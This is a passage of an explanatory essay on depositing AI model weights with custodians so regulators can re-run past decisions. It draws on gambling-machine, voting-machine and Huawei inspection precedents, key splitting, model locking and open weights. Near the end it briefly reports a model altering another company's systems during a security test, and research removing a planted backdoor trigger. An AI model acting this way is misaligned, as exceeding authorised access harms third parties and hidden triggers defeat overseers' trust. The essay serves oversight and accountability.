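A deposit that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. If the benefits vendor went bankrupt, the agency would want the newest version of the fraud model, but a claimant who lost payments in June would need the version in use then. The vendor could fulfil a continuity contract by overwriting the old deposit at every update, which would destroy the claimant's evidence.

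OpenAI had locked away the main model in the Hugging Face inquiry. With a sealed copy of it, the investigators could have tested their explanations later on an isolated machine.

Developers also retire models, sometimes within a year or two of release. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That keeps old versions available as evidence, but Anthropic still decides who may use them. The promise need not outlast the company, so it would not help with continuity if Anthropic shut down.

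### What a faithful re-run needs

Source code is usually enough to rebuild a conventional program. To repeat what an AI system did, a custodian needs:

- the weights, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens;
- the inference code, which runs the model, and its settings, such as the number format and the degree of randomness;
- the system prompt;
- the filters, and any rules that send some requests to a different model;
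- the tools that the model can use, such as a search of employers' records;
- the retrieval data, meaning documents that the system looks up and adds to a request, such as benefit rules;
- a version history with the date of every change to any of these.

Tools are a particular problem because a search of a live database may return different records in September than it did in June. Someone therefore has to save each search's results at the time. The agency can keep these results itself, so the custodian needn't hold claimants' personal details.

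A missing entry in the version history could mislead an investigator. Suppose the custodian has the March version of the fraud model but not the line the vendor added to the prompt in June. A re-run of 3,000 honest claims would produce about 60 wrongful referrals, while the agency's records would show about 114. The investigator might blame caseworkers for the other 54.

The custodian can catch such gaps by replaying a random sample of the agency's logged claims on the deposited system and comparing the answers.

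### Gambling machines in Nevada

Nevada has one of the most developed systems for checking that casinos run the software the state approved. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026), a casino may not offer a gambling machine until the state has approved it, except in an official trial. The rules focus on the "control program", meaning any code that affects whether a bet wins or loses, and largely exclude graphics and sound.

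An independent laboratory first examines the gambling machine. In its report, the laboratory must attest that the source code it reviewed produces "materially identical software" to the production version it tested, and must list hashes of the files as they will appear once installed. Inspectors can then hash the files in a machine on the casino floor and compare the hashes with the list. The state can order a casino to remove a machine whose approval it has suspended or revoked (Nevada Revised Statutes 463.305).

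The laboratories work for the manufacturers, but they must report any attempt to influence them and give the Board "immediate and unfettered access" to their premises. A tester who used to work for a manufacturer may not inspect a product they worked on there until a year after joining the laboratory.

The regulation specifies SHA-1, an old hash function, unless the Board's chair approves another method. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare a harmless file and a rigged one with the same hash. A scheme for AI weights should use a newer function.

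The other weakness is that the inspector may cheat, so a custodian needs supervision too. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Board, altered the equipment that inspectors used to check slot machines so that it installed his own cheating code.

### Source code for voting machines

Several US states require makers of voting systems to deposit their source code, but someone also has to check that the machines run the deposited code. In 2003 an audit found uncertified Diebold software in all 17 California counties that used the company's equipment. A deposited copy of the certified version would not have matched the uncertified software in use there.

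In 2005, North Carolina required voting-machine makers to deposit all the software relevant to a system's operation. Diebold said it could not supply the source code of other companies' components, such as Microsoft's Windows, and asked a court to protect it from penalties. The judge dismissed the request, and Diebold left the state's market. Similarly, a benefits vendor that built its product on another developer's model may have no weights to deposit, so the agency would need the developer to join the escrow agreement.

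A deposit also achieves little until a competent person reads it. In 2007 California asked university researchers to examine the code of voting machines from three makers, whose systems had already passed official testing. Within a few months the researchers found serious security flaws in all three systems, and the state put strict conditions on their further use.

### Huawei's code in Banbury

The British government tried continuous inspection. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to examine the Chinese company's equipment for UK phone networks. Huawei owned the centre, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official oversaw it.

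The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in its *2016 Annual Report* that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Its *2018 Annual Report* offered only "limited assurance". According to Commsrisk, one reason was that the software in British networks might differ from the software the centre had examined.

Engineers compile source code into a binary, the form that a machine runs. The centre wanted to compile Huawei's code itself and get the same binary that phone companies had installed. This is difficult because compiling can insert dates or file locations into the binary, and a different version of one tool can change the result. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* also reports that Huawei had poor control over security-critical software from other companies.

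According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei supplied code for eight product builds in 2020 that the centre, then ten years old, could easily link to deployed products. Huawei promised to do the same for all official releases of carrier products sold in the UK from December 2020.

The work had value even without that link. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment that connects homes and offices to the network, and Huawei later fixed them. A flaw in the inspected code gave phone companies good reason to check their own equipment, though a clean result would have been much weaker evidence that their equipment was safe, since it might have been running different code.

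The centre also depended on Huawei in practical ways. In 2020, Huawei was late in supplying hardware for six of nine requests, though the board judged that this did no harm. The board was more concerned that a contractual matter had limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

AI weights avoid part of this difficulty because they are data rather than compiled code. A custodian can directly compare the hashes of the deposited and deployed files. The inference code and filters are ordinary software and could cause the same trouble that Huawei's did.

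### The machines and staff a custodian needs

Storing a large model is easy. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Keeping 20 versions a year would take 20 terabytes.

Running the model is much harder than storing it, because the weights have to fit in the memory of the AI chips. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, so the custodian needs at least two servers to hold 1,000 gigabytes of weights. That leaves 280 gigabytes for the model's working memory. If the model uses two bytes per parameter, the custodian needs four servers. Newer chips have more memory, but large developers also train bigger models to use them.

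Ten days of continuous testing on 16 chips would cost about $11,500, assuming $3 per chip-hour. The staff would cost far more. The Huawei centre had 39 people in 2020 and produced 30 reports, and its new recruits typically waited six months for security clearance. A custodian with no engineers could store a deposit safely for years without knowing whether it worked.

### Splitting the key

A custodian can encrypt the deposit and divide the decryption key among several holders, so that no single person can open it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets any three of five holders rebuild the key.

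Suppose the key is the number 7. The person splitting it picks two random numbers, here 2 and 3, and writes f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x². The five holders receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23, f(3) = 40, f(4) = 63 and f(5) = 92. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out f(0), which is the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two points are consistent with every possible key. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, so two holders learn nothing about the key.

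In the benefits case, the holders might be the regulator, a court, the agency, the vendor and a university. The vendor could not block a release that three others supported, and the regulator could not open the deposit alone. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of losing its share to theft, the chance of three or more shares being stolen would be about 0.12%.

*Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* (2026), which concerns digital assets, describes another method, in which a separate copy of the secret is sealed for each group that may open it. If any three of five holders may open the secret, there are ten copies. If one holder becomes untrustworthy, destroying that holder's part disables six copies and leaves four usable. The paper also recommends contracts that bind custodians to fixed release conditions, and a log of every release.

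Splitting the key protects the deposit only until three holders combine their shares. If they do this on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the weights. They should instead release the key into a secure enclave, where a test such as the one Schnabl and colleagues designed can run without exposing the weights. The custodian also has to verify the deposit this way, or the vendor could encrypt a useless file and nobody would know until they needed it.

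### Theft, government misuse and stale copies

Escrow, like other kinds of outside access, adds to the risk of theft. MIRI (2024), a research institute that favours strict limits on AI development, points to Meta's LLaMA-1, whose weights leaked in 2023 after Meta shared them with approved researchers. The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would class unauthorised access to a leading model's weights as a critical safety incident. RAND outlines several ways to enforce security standards on developers, including government rules and certification by an industry consortium. A custodian would have to meet standards at least as strict, because it might hold several companies' models in one place.

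A government agency could also misuse deposited weights by removing the model's safeguards and using it for surveillance or hacking. The US government already has considerable influence over access to models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an executive order under which developers voluntarily let the government see models above a classified threshold before anyone else. In August, the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

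*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) advises against holding people's identities in escrow wherever courts cannot be shown to constrain the authority that holds them. The same test suits model weights, and splitting the key among holders in one government would not pass it.

A deposit also goes out of date. Nevada normally requires manufacturers to get approval before changing a gambling machine. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) set a fee of $1,800 per component for the first four hours of review. For online gambling, the state lets companies make some minor changes as soon as they have notified it, and gives them 180 days to file the full paperwork. An AI scheme could also allow such changes on notice, but it should require the deposit at once, since copying a new system prompt takes seconds. The custodian could then verify a sample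 of the changes.

Whether escrow is worth these risks depends on the system. A fraud-scoring model is of little use to a foreign spy, and its old versions may determine whether thousands of people get their money back, so escrow seems well worth the risk. Theft of one of the most capable models could do great harm. For those models, it might be safer for the developer to keep sealed copies on its own secure machines, under a legal duty to preserve them, and give the regulator a hash. The regulator would then depend on the developer to produce the file, but could use the hash to detect a wrong one.

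### Whether any regulator holds a leading developer's weights

No regulator is publicly known to hold a leading AI developer's weights in escrow, though classified arrangements may exist. Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme for holding them this way.

The European Commission can demand access to weights for an evaluation, but this power does not create a standing deposit. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would go furthest. Besides the weights, the Energy Department could ask for the "interface engine or other implementation", which might cover prompts and filters. But the bill does not specify how the department would store this material, who could use it, or when it would be deleted. It would also require the department to develop options that include "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems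 likely. A developer could reasonably fear that a deposit made for testing would later be used for nationalization.

The US government tests AI models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the government had run more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards. Testers with this access can examine a model while the developer offers it, but may have nothing to run after the developer withdraws it.

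Other proposals cover parts of an escrow scheme. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments keep a register of facts about each leading model, such as its size, training data and test results. Developers would review their entries twice a year. The register would not hold weights, though it could easily include a hash. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a possible public trust that would hold a developer's encrypted weights, or a hash of them, to check that the developer deploys the model it trained. The paper acknowledges that the trust could do little if the developer alone had the final weights.

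*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) objects that a third party acceptable to both sides is hard to find and often too expensive. It proposes that the developer publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights and data, then answer each audit question with a zero-knowledge proof. This removes the need for a custodian and an extra copy. But a bankrupt vendor can't answer audit questions, and if the committed files have been deleted, the commitment alone can't show how the model behaved.

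### Model locking

Under model locking, an outside body holds a key to a model's encrypted weights but not a copy of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. The developer can train and test the model on those chips but cannot deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body, or several parties together, release the key.

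Locking would make stolen weights useless and give the oversight body a veto over release. It would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally, and the body would have nothing to inspect unless it also had the weights. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the hardware needs one to five years of research.

### Small models released for study

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that each developer of a leading model also release a small "analog" of it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and be trained on the same data and on the large model's outputs. The developer would publish the analog's weights within one to three months of deploying the large model. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000.

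The proposal depends on whether findings carry over from small models to large ones. In one cited experiment, researchers removed a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then adapted the fix for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. This is encouraging, but the largest model was only six times the size of the smallest, whereas a real analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the model it stands in for.

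Upadhyay and colleagues all work for Martian, a company that does this kind of research. Their proposal would help researchers develop inspection methods, but an analog is poor evidence about a particular decision by the large model. The analog could treat a claim differently, and its developer could fail to reproduce one of the large model's flaws, deliberately or not.

### Openly released weights

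When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable machines can inspect the model without permission, and the developer can't withdraw access if it dislikes the findings. In August 2026, Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reported that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The previous version had altered another company's systems during a security test. Outsiders could use the weights to check the new version for similar behaviour.

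This permanence is also the main objection to publishing weights. If inspectors find a flaw after release, it stays in every copy already downloaded. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can modify and redistribute published weights where the developer cannot see them. It cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

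*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists intermediate options, such as giving access only to approved researchers, and stresses that outsiders need documentation and test data as well as weights. The LLaMA-1 leak suggests that weights shared only with researchers can end up public.

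Published weights also cover only part of a deployed system. If the benefits vendor built its product on an open model, the regulator could download the original but not the vendor's retrained version, prompt, filters or retrieval data. Vendors often store the changes from retraining in a small file, separate from the original weights. The agency could require the vendor to deposit that file and the other missing parts. Together they would take far less space than a complete model and be of little value to a thief.
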